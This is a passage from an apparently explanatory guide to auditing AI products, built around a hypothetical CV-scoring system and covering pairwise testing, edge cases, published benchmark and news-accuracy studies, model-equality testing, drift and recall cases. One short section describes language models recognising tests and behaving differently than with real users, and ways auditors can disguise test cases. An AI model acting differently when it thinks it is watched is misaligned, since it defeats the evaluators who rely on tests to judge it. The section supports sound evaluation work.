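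*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) uses a more direct check for speech. The tester masks a spoken number in a recording and checks whether the model writes it anyway. The researchers repeated this with added noise and echo, but they consider the echo results weaker evidence because some of the sound can carry past the masked part.

An auditor can make tuning harder by keeping some types of change secret and generating new cases for each audit. Castleman and colleagues designed their method for this purpose, and it can build new pairs of CVs from current job advertisements. The vendor's best defence is to remove the irrelevant difference before the input reaches the model. The published software for Clef, one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, sorts the possible answers into a fixed order, so reversing the list has no effect. The recruitment vendor could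 sort the sections of a CV in the same way, and the auditor would then need to test whether the software identifies them correctly.

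## Sets of rare and difficult cases

To find out how the recruitment product treats people who spent fifteen years caring for a relative, an auditor has to collect or write applications from such people deliberately. A random sample of 300 will include very few of them, and changing the font or layout of an ordinary CV will not produce one.

ISO's draft standard on neural networks describes two ways to decide which cases to include. In the top-down method, testers divide the domain of use into conditions. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, might list kinds of weather, light and road. Testers using the bottom-up method start with observed failures and work out what kinds of input caused them. The draft recommends the top-down method at the start of a project, when there are usually no failures to learn from.

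### Dividing up the domain of use

The auditor lists the ways in which applications differ (factors) and a few values of each (levels). A short list for the recruitment product might have four factors with three levels each:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| File | Word, PDF, scan |
| Layout | One column, two columns, table |
| Work history | Continuous, gap of ten years or more, contradictory dates |
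| Degree | From an existing university, from a closed university, none |

These make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. An auditor could test them all, but each extra three-level factor triples the number, and ten such factors would give 59,049.

Pairwise testing needs far fewer cases. It requires only that each level of one factor appears at least once with each level of every other factor. Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 54 combinations to cover. One application covers six of them. The auditor therefore needs at least nine applications, and these nine are enough:

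| | File | Layout | Work history | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Word | One column | Continuous | Existing university |
| 2 | Word | Two columns | Long gap | Closed university |
| 3 | Word | Table | Contradictory dates | None |
| 4 | PDF | One column | Long gap | None |
| 5 | PDF | Two columns | Contradictory dates | Existing university |
| 6 | PDF | Table | Continuous | Closed university |
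| 7 | Scan | One column | Contradictory dates | Closed university |
| 8 | Scan | Two columns | Continuous | None |
| 9 | Scan | Table | Long gap | Existing university |

Application 8 is the only scan with two columns. To check whether that combination affects the score, the auditor can submit the same CV as a one-column Word file and compare the two scores. The set would miss a fault that appears only when a scanned two-column CV also has contradictory dates, because the dates in application 8 are consistent. The nine applications contain 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three levels, and a set of 27 applications can cover all 108.

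When a factor is a number, the auditor should choose levels at any limit and just either side of it. If a job advertisement asks for five years' experience, the auditor might test applicants with 4 years and 11 months, exactly 5 years, and 5 years and 1 month. Zeros and unusually large values are also worth testing. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo recall that a zero in one database field crashed the network of the warship USS Yorktown and disabled the ship. The Ariane 5 rocket failed because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's and the software could not convert the larger number.

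### How many conditions combine to cause a failure

Pairwise testing works well only if few failures need three or more conditions at once. Kuhn and Wallace examined 15 years of American medical device recalls. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 109 had records detailed enough to show which conditions triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 per cent of these 109 faults, and the most complicated needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and again found no failure that needed more than six.

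NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. It means testers can find most faults without trying every combination. A device with 20 inputs and 10 values for each has 10^20 combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues report that one tool covers all pairs in 180 tests. They estimate that covering all combinations of four values might take 20,000 tests. NIST describes coverage of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect. Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing* reports that such test sets have found as many faults as exhaustive testing while using 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

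Testing pairs of conditions is sometimes not enough. On NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, pairwise tests detected over 80 per cent of two kinds of planning fault but only about half of the faults in the planning engine and its interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events, which is a serious limitation for agents. Their data include only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed, and a failure that occurs only when eight conditions combine is less likely to be reported.

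There is much less evidence that the rule holds for machine learning. A conventional program contains explicit conditions, such as NIST's example "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2", most of which involve only a few variables. A neural network computes its output from the whole input, so a mistake may depend on a combination of hundreds of words or pixels.

NIST researchers recommend testing combinations of inputs, partly because the usual way of measuring test coverage does not work for neural networks. Testers of safety-critical software measure how much of the code their tests execute, but a neural network runs much the same calculations whatever the input. Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak conclude that testers of such systems should instead measure coverage of input combinations and sequences, although they said empirical studies were still to come. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data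 Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) point out that accidents often involve a combination of conditions, as when a car's camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) selected images of handwritten digits by their combinations of features and showed that this can produce test sets that stress a model. But *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised applications of the method to deep learning, and *TestifAI* (2026) describes predicting a model's behaviour under several simultaneous changes as a remaining challenge. Pairwise coverage is a sensible way to spread tests across an AI product's domain of use, but it does not justify a vendor's claim that its tests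 were effectively exhaustive.

Learned models also tend to fail on only some of the inputs that share a combination. If the recruitment product misreads one in five scanned two-column CVs, testing with application 8 alone has an 80 per cent chance of missing the fault. With ten different CVs for each row of the table, or 90 in all, that chance falls to 11 per cent.

### Starting from known failures

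A top-down list contains only the factors somebody thought of, but the auditor can find others in complaints, incident reports and logs. For the recruitment product, the auditor might look for applications where a recruiter overruled the score, or files from which the converter extracted almost no text.

Suppose an Indonesian applicant who has only one name complains that her name appeared in the summary as "unknown candidate". Adding her application to the test set would let the auditor check whether the vendor has fixed this one case. The auditor learns more by writing a group of related cases, such as applicants with two surnames, an apostrophe in the name, or a different name on their degree certificate.

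Complaints are an incomplete source of edge cases because rejected applicants rarely learn why the product scored them as it did. Recruiters' corrections are also incomplete because they include only errors that a recruiter noticed. Many other edge cases are discovered only after release.

### Humanity's First Exam

Researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google have built a whole benchmark from the bottom up. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports how 18 language models did on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front with no steam rising from them. An auditor working from the top down would probably not have listed this as a difficult case.

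The researchers began with widely shared social-media posts in which language models made basic mistakes. They used a pilot set of 500 questions to identify 23 skills, then wrote new questions so that the models could not have seen them in training. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure would be surprising. This left 321 questions.

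*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam that tests 20 skills. The finished exam has 136 families of four questions, each made up of an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. A model passes a family on the strict measure only if it answers all four questions correctly on repeated attempts. The lenient measure gives credit if any of four attempts succeeds.

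| Result | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Correct answers on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Families passed on the lenient measure | 100% |
| Families passed on the strict measure | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol second and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon third. With only 136 families, the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. If each family counts as a single pass or failure, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the top score is about 87 to 96 per cent.

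*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. These included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 per cent) and miscounted objects (23 per cent). Pictures accompany 58 per cent of the questions (316 of 544), so the number of pictures does not fully explain the share of visual errors. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. A vendor whose product reads scanned documents should therefore not assume that a higher reasoning setting will correct its mistakes.

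Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the hardest thing it can do at least once, and hide its floor, the level it reaches every time. For example, the top five models all get a perfect score on the lenient measure. Some of the gap between the lenient and strict scores is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent answers all right only 89 per cent of the time. The strict score shows what a small error rate means for a user who needs every answer to be correct, more than it reveals a new kind of fault.

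How the researchers chose the questions also limits what the scores mean. At least one of the five older models had already failed the original question in each family, so the 2 to 4 per cent of wrong answers does not estimate how often models fail easy questions in general. The selection may also favour newer models, because the researchers chose questions based on the older models' failures, not theirs. The exam tests models on single questions, without the tools and other software that surround a model in a product.

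Google has published only 112 of the exam's questions to keep developers from tuning their models to it. It is also running a public competition until 15 December 2026 for everyday tasks that current models get wrong.

### Automatic search

A search program can look for failures that neither users nor testers have found. For example, the auditor could give it a CV that scores 75 and a list of formatting changes that should not affect the score. The program tries each change, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and tries further changes to that version. It stops when the score falls below 60 or no change lowers it further. The auditor then has to check whether a real applicant might send the resulting CV, and group the failures by cause, since a search often finds the same fault hundreds of times.

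Language models can also write test cases, but they need specific instructions. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) reports on tests that three models wrote for conventional online software. Without guidance, the models produced valid inputs that did not test boundary conditions. In one system, one model's tests covered all 14 known failure types when the researchers varied the instructions, while all three models together covered 64 per cent of them with the best single set of instructions. An auditor may therefore cover more failure types by varying the instructions to one model than by giving the same instructions to several.

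A search that finds no failures does not prove that a product is safe. ISO's draft likewise says that statistical methods for exploring inputs can find counterexamples but cannot guarantee that none remain.

### Small subgroups

The auditor should also compare results between groups of applicants, such as people in different occupations or people with and without a career gap, because a good average can hide poor results for a small group. ISO's draft treats simple comparisons like this as performance analysis and uses "robustness" only for how a system responds to unusual or unwanted conditions.

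Comparing many small groups produces false alarms. Suppose the product fails on 4 per cent of applications in every one of 20 occupations, and the auditor tests 50 applications from each. On average, two applications per occupation will fail. Any one occupation has about a 5 per cent chance of five or more failures, which would look like a failure rate of 10 per cent or higher. The chance that this happens in at least one of the 20 occupations is 63 per cent. The auditor should therefore test new applications from that occupation before reporting a fault.

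The vendor's training data may not show which groups are at risk. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of how several classical machine learning methods performed on a public dataset when the data were skewed, with some combinations of features much more common than others. Skew could raise performance as well as lower it. Standard measures of which features matter most to a model did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not necessarily remove it. The study was small, but it suggests that auditors have to test groups directly. A vendor that responds to a poor result by collecting more training data should test the affected group again.

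### From the test set to the failure rate in use

The failure rate on a set of edge cases is usually much higher than the rate in use. Suppose the recruitment product fails on 0.5 per cent of ordinary applications, which make up 98 per cent of use, and on 20 per cent of edge cases, which make up the other 2 per cent. To find the overall rate, the auditor multiplies each failure rate by its share of use and adds the results:

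0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.49% + 0.40% = 0.89%

A test set with equal numbers of ordinary and edge cases would show a very different rate:

0.50 × 0.5% + 0.50 × 20% = 10.25%

The product is the same in both calculations. The second figure is more than 11 times as high because the tester included 25 times as many edge cases as occur in normal use.

The weights need evidence too. A claim by the vendor that its failure rate is below 1 per cent would be true if edge cases made up 2 per cent of applications, but false if they made up more than about 2.6 per cent. The share also differs between customers. Edge cases might make up 15 per cent of applications to an employer with a programme for people returning to work, which would raise the overall failure rate to 3.4 per cent. This is why ISO's draft counts a changed mix of users as a change of domain.

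Weighting works only if the edge cases in the test resemble those that occur in actual use. If the auditor found them with a search program, or kept only questions that a model had already got wrong, a failure rate of 20 per cent mostly reflects how the auditor chose them. To get a rate that can be weighted, the auditor should define an edge case by a feature that can be seen before testing, such as a career gap of at least ten years, and then draw at random from past applications that fit the definition.

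### When the edge-case rate matters more

The weighted rate tells an employer how many failures to expect. For other purposes, the unweighted rate on edge cases is more useful.

One such purpose is comparing versions. Suppose an update cuts the failure rate on edge cases from 20 to 10 per cent, which lowers the overall rate only from 0.89 to 0.69 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, an auditor would need to test each version on about 31,000 randomly drawn applications, or on only about 200 edge cases.

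Some products exist to deal with rare cases. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a fraud detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9 per cent of the time but catches no fraud. The bank needs to know the detector's failure rate on fraudulent payments.

The edge-case rate also matters more when a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. An insulin pump that gives a dangerous dose whenever a sensor reading is missing is unacceptable, even if its average failure rate is low. Approval rules for automated vehicles require tests of specified critical situations, including ones that drivers rarely encounter.

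In recruitment, the strongest reason to report the edge-case rate is that the failures affect the same group of people. Among 100,000 applications, the product would fail on 400 of the 2,000 edge cases and 490 of the 98,000 others, so edge cases would make up 2 per cent of applications but 45 per cent of failures. Each applicant in the edge-case group would have a one in five chance of a failure, and if the group is mostly women returning to work after caring for relatives, the result may also be evidence of discrimination. The auditor should therefore set a separate acceptance threshold for the group before the test, so that good results for other applicants cannot compensate for missing it.

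## Evidence from products in use

The tests described so far rely on cases that an auditor chose or wrote. Once a product is on sale, outsiders can also test it through the interface its customers use, and the provider can record what it does with real cases. Outside tests need no help from the provider, and records can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. But the provider may change the product during or soon after the study, so the auditor has to establish which version the evidence comes from.

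### News answers from AI assistants

In 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, led the study and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

The organisers chose 30 questions that audiences had searched for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", without regard to difficulty. Each broadcaster put them to the free version of every assistant between 24 May and 10 June 2025, translating them where necessary and starting a new conversation each time. One broadcaster did this in two languages, so there were 23 rounds and 2,760 possible answers. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

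They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31 per cent of answers. For example, a link did not support the claim, or the answer had no source. Twenty per cent had a significant problem with accuracy. In late May, three of the assistants still named Francis as pope, although he had died in April, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, against 30 to 37 per cent for the others, mainly because of its sourcing. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in between 18 and 22 per cent of their answers.

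The 45 per cent figure is less precise than one based on 2,709 independent answers would be, because these answers cover only 30 questions, some much harder than others. Leaving sourcing aside, 9 per cent of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48 per cent of those about whether Trump was starting a trade war. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points either way. Even if the correlation between answers to the same question is only 0.05, the design effect is about 5.5 and the margin of error is more than 4 points.

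The conditions also differed from ordinary use. The broadcasters began each question with a request to use their own reporting where possible, and those that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The graders worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, so they may have been strict. Hiding the assistants' names protects the comparison between assistants from this bias, but strict grading could still raise the overall level of problems reported. Project teams checked every problem that a journalist had marked as significant, which removes false alarms better than it finds missed errors.

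The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's own answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent. It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from the assistants. The first round used paid versions of three of them and the second used free ones, which probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was. But the organisers of the second round had to fix the questions further in advance, so fewer questions concerned developing stories, which are difficult for assistants.

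The figures describe products that have since changed. By 16 October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to a GPT-5 model. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 results in July 2026. The 2025 results are now useful mainly as a baseline for a new round.

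In a newer and narrower test, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. After Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv, for example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Rejecting a false premise is a different task from summarising the news accurately, so this result does not update the 45 per cent. It does show that a good result for chatbots may not hold for AI search summaries. The EBU study had left out Google's summaries because they often did not appear for its questions.

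### Legal research tools

Outside audits can also check a seller's claims. In 2024, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from Lexis+ AI, a tool that looks up legal documents and uses a language model to write an answer from them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested it and two Thomson Reuters tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which a journal published in 2025.

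The researchers registered 202 questions publicly before the test, so that they could not later favour the ones that produced bad answers. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar examinations, and 70 concerned law that differs between jurisdictions or had changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the product's chat window and graded the answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no proper support. Another grader regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed with them on 85 per cent. Adjusted for chance, the agreement was 0.77.

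Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 per cent of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33 per cent. With 202 questions, the Wilson intervals are about 12 to 23 per cent and 27 to 40 per cent, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but 62 per cent of its answers were incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21 per cent of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, as did nearly half of the answers from each of the other two products. An auditor should report refusals separately, since a product can lower its error rate by answering less.

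Longer answers have more statements that can be wrong, and answers from Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Counting errors per statement as well as per answer would show how much of the difference in error rates comes from length.

LexisNexis's claim might still be true if it means only that each link leads to a real document. But a real document doesn't help a lawyer if it contradicts the answer. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the court had decided. An auditor who tests an advertised claim has to settle what its words mean before grading the tool's answers.

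Magesh and colleagues ran their questions between March and May 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool shortly after they tested the first, and they say their results do not cover it. The study is good evidence that the advertising overstated what the tools could do that spring, but weak evidence about the tools on sale in late 2026. Anyone repeating the study should write new questions.

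### Establishing which system was tested

The same study shows that an audit can easily miss the relevant product. Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research three times, so their first results covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which lawyers use on the same Westlaw platform. The company granted access after those results appeared. The two tools behave very differently, partly because Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides by the company's own lawyers while AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, so a finding about "Westlaw's AI" is ambiguous unless it names the tool.

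The auditor also has to choose between testing the consumer product and testing the developer interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. An API often lets the tester choose a dated version of the model, as Magesh and colleagues did when they compared the legal tools with the GPT-4 Turbo of 9 April 2024. A consumer product may add a hidden prompt, web searches, filters and a memory of earlier conversations, and it may not show which model it uses. In the EBU study, Copilot and Perplexity offered free users no choice of model. To support a claim about what customers experience, the auditor has to test the product they use. For the recruitment product, this means uploading CV files to the vendor's website as an employer would.

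An assistant asked which model it is may repeat an outdated name from its training data, so its answer does not reliably identify the model. The auditor should record details that can be checked: the date and time, the subscription, the account's country and language, the settings, any version number, and the full output with its links.

Test results can depend on the tester's country and language. When the EBU ran its test, Google offered its AI Mode only in the United States, and the assistants gave direct sources more consistently in English than in other languages. Companies may also release a new version to some customers before others, so two testers in the same office may be using different versions.

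Auditors can check whether a product changes during the audit by asking it the same small set of questions at the beginning, middle and end. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the results probably cover two versions, and the auditor should report each version's results separately. For generated text, detecting such a change requires a statistical test that can distinguish it from ordinary variation.

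### Testing whether two models are the same

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, provide such a test. The tester collects around ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the service in question, and the same number from a reference. The reference can be a copy of the original model on the tester's own computer, or the same service at an earlier date. The tester then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character:

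distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two groups

Suppose any two answers match at 30 per cent of positions on average, whichever group they come from. The distance is 30 + 30 − 60 = 0. If the service's answers match one another more often (40 per cent) but match the reference answers less often (28 per cent), the distance is 30 + 40 − 56 = 14. Chance alone will produce small distances, so the tester can mix all the answers, divide them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the distance is at least as large as the real one. If that happens less than 1 per cent of the time, the service probably differs from the reference.

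Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by storing the parameters with fewer digits, which makes a model cheaper to run. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77 per cent. It detected the mildest reduction in digits much less often.

In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 services through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar and compared a service's outputs with reference answers, which the researchers could produce themselves because Meta publishes the models' parameters. They produced these answers at two normal levels of numerical precision and flagged a service only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 of the 31, though they would have expected less than one false alarm at the significance level they used. Perplexity's services failed every test,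 and one was about as far from Meta's model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the outputs.

All the services from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. The researchers disclose this connection and say that no company saw the results before publication. They have also released their software and a million model outputs so others can check the method.

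A service that fails this test differs from the reference but is not necessarily worse. On programming tasks, distance from the reference was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. A failure means that published results for the original model may not apply to the service. A pass is weaker evidence, because the test covers only the sampled prompts and may miss small changes. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to companies that resell access to well-known models, and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" was distinguishable from OpenAI's. The paper warns against treating a pass as proof that the reseller is supplying the model it names.

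The recruitment vendor cannot run its rented language model on its own computers, but it can use earlier outputs as the reference. It could generate ten summaries for each of 25 invented applications every month and compare them with those from the month of the original audit. If the comparison detects a change, the vendor should repeat the consistency and robustness tests.

### The prime-number test

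Drift is a change in behaviour over time. A 2023 study shows how a poor choice of test cases can exaggerate it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. They first reported that its accuracy in judging whether a number was prime had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent.

All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. A test in which every question has the same correct answer cannot distinguish ability from a default answer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested the model on numbers that were not prime. They argued that it had mostly changed its default answer from "prime" to "not prime" without losing any real ability.

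In a revised version of the study, half the numbers were prime. Accuracy still fell, but from 84 to 51 per cent, about what a program would score by always giving the same answer. The model's behaviour had therefore changed a great deal, as the researchers said, but the first test greatly overstated the loss of accuracy.

In another result, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around its code and the researchers ran the output unchanged. That matters to a customer whose software also does this, but it does not mean the model had become worse at programming. An auditor of the recruitment product could make either mistake, by testing only applicants who deserve an interview or by using a grader that detects licences only under a particular heading.

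### The provider's own records

A provider can see every case, what each component did with it and which version was running. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and other provisions require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For the recruitment product, a useful log would include the text that the converter extracted, the score, the summary, the versions of both models and the prompt, and whether the recruiter followed the score. An auditor could then rerun a disputed application on the version that first processed it and count how many other applicants sent the same kind of file. Some mistakes will not show up in the log, because the entry looks normal if, for example, the converter skips half a CV without an error message.

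Drift alarms compare recent records with those from an earlier period. One measure that banks use for credit scoring is the population stability index. The analyst sorts the cases into groups, calculates the following for each group and adds up the results:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If scans rise from 2 to 10 per cent of applications, the population stability index is 0.08 × ln(0.10/0.02) − 0.08 × ln(0.90/0.98), or about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves investigation and one above 0.25 is a major change. Rerunning a fixed set of old applications helps to find the cause of a high value. If their scores have moved, the product has changed, but if only the live scores have moved, the applicants have probably changed.

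A provider that checks 20 stable quantities every day at the 5 per cent significance level should expect about one false alarm a day, and its staff may soon stop investigating alarms.

Monitoring whether the decisions are right is harder. An employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how those it rejected would have performed, so staff appraisals would not show that a product had wrongly rejected everyone with a career gap. The provider can ask recruiters to read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the product's scores. Recruiters who read a hundred a month would quickly discover if one in ten rejections were wrong, but not if one in 500 were.

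Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still complies with the Act. This monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and may use data from deployers or other sources. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two for the disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authority, the provider must not alter the system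 in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Otherwise, an update could remove evidence that auditors need.

The recruitment product is unlikely to cause a death, but it could breach anti-discrimination law. Someone would have to compare groups of applicants to notice the breach, because a single rejection would not reveal it. Reporting under Article 73 therefore depends on the quality of the provider's analysis under Article 72.

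In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. It noted that many current evaluations rely on past data or fixed benchmarks, which may not predict how a device will behave as patients, equipment and clinical practice change. The request did not set new requirements. Under earlier FDA guidance, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing future updates and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make updates that pass those tests without a new application.

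### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a driverless Waymo taxi going around such a bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then and were driving about two million more each week, so NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

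Waymo told the regulator that its cars had received 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, with no collisions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo wrote a software fix, validated it successfully and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, in the form of a software update.

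The Robot Report wrote that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem, and that the district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off children. At least three happened after 17 November, when the fix was complete, according to The Washington Times (2025). The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining the Austin cases, including one from 12 January 2026.

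On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says the defect could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the inquiry is not a finding against the company and that the total number of incidents is not public.

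Neither statement gives a failure rate. NHTSA's first investigation ran for about a year, nearly all of it after the fix, so most incidents could fall in that period even if the rate had dropped. Waymo's count since March includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car receives a citation only if somebody records the violation and acts on it. To judge the fix, an investigator needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met, and how many they passed, before and after it. The later incidents show that the fix was incomplete, although Waymo had validated it.

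The case also shows why ordinary driving is an inefficient way to find such faults. At two million miles a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks is roughly one per 1.2 million miles. A tester driving at random would need about 3.6 million miles for a 95 per cent chance of at least one citation. Repeated tests with a bus on a closed road would find the fault in far less driving, but only if the testers had thought to vary the details that triggered it.

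When a provider has no fix yet, it can restrict the conditions in which its product is used. According to NHTSA, Waymo issued a recall in 2026 because its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and it tightened its weather limits while it developed a remedy. In another recall, Waymo's cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, and NHTSA reports that the company restricted freeway driving. The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction.

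### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

A product may behave differently in use than in testing, even if nobody has changed it. Real applicants send files that the testers did not anticipate. Recruiters with 200 applications to read may rely on the score more than recruiters in the trial did, so a human check that caught most errors in the trial may catch few in practice.

Some products can recognise a test and behave differently during it. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and reduce their pollution only during the test. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust gases on the road.

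A language model that detects signs of a test may behave better, or simply differently, than it would with a real user, even if nobody programmed it to. Recent models' output often includes remarks that they may be in a test. Such changes in behavior matter most in tests of misconduct by agents, where the scenarios tend to be dramatic and artificial. They probably matter less for CV scoring, but an auditor who fills 300 applications with names like "Test Candidate 14" takes an unnecessary risk.

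To check whether a product could recognize test cases, an auditor can mix them with real ones and ask a person or another model to pick them out. If the guesses are no better than chance, the product may also have little basis for telling them apart. With the employer's permission, the auditor can also submit test applications through the normal website without telling the vendor when they will arrive, and have the employer remove them before a recruiter reviews them.

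The auditor can also take a random sample of past applications from the log and rerun them on the same version of the product. If the converter fails on 1 per cent of them in the test but failed on 4 per cent when they first arrived, the test setup differs from real use in a way that affects the results. For example, a busy server might have cut off long files, which the auditor could confirm by repeating the test when the server is busy, such as on a Monday morning.

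## Official tests and enforcement cases

A public authority can set the tests for an AI product, or it can let the company design them and then review the results. The four programmes below differ mainly in how much the authority decides in advance. Singapore's was a voluntary pilot with no legal force, but it illustrates the work involved in testing products one by one.

| | China: generative AI services | UN: automated driving | New York City: hiring tools | Singapore: pilot |
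|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the test covers | Unacceptable content and refusals | Driving, and how the manufacturer manages safety | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Risks specific to each application |
| Who tests | The provider or an outside institution | The manufacturer, then an official assessor | An independent auditor | A specialist firm |
| Number of cases | At least 1,000, plus 300 for each refusal test | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
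| Pass mark | 90% acceptable answers, plus limits on refusals | As safe as a competent and careful human driver | None | None |
| If the product fails | It does not comply, which can block registration | The authority can refuse approval | No penalty for a poor result, only for a missing audit | No legal consequence |

### China's standard for generative AI

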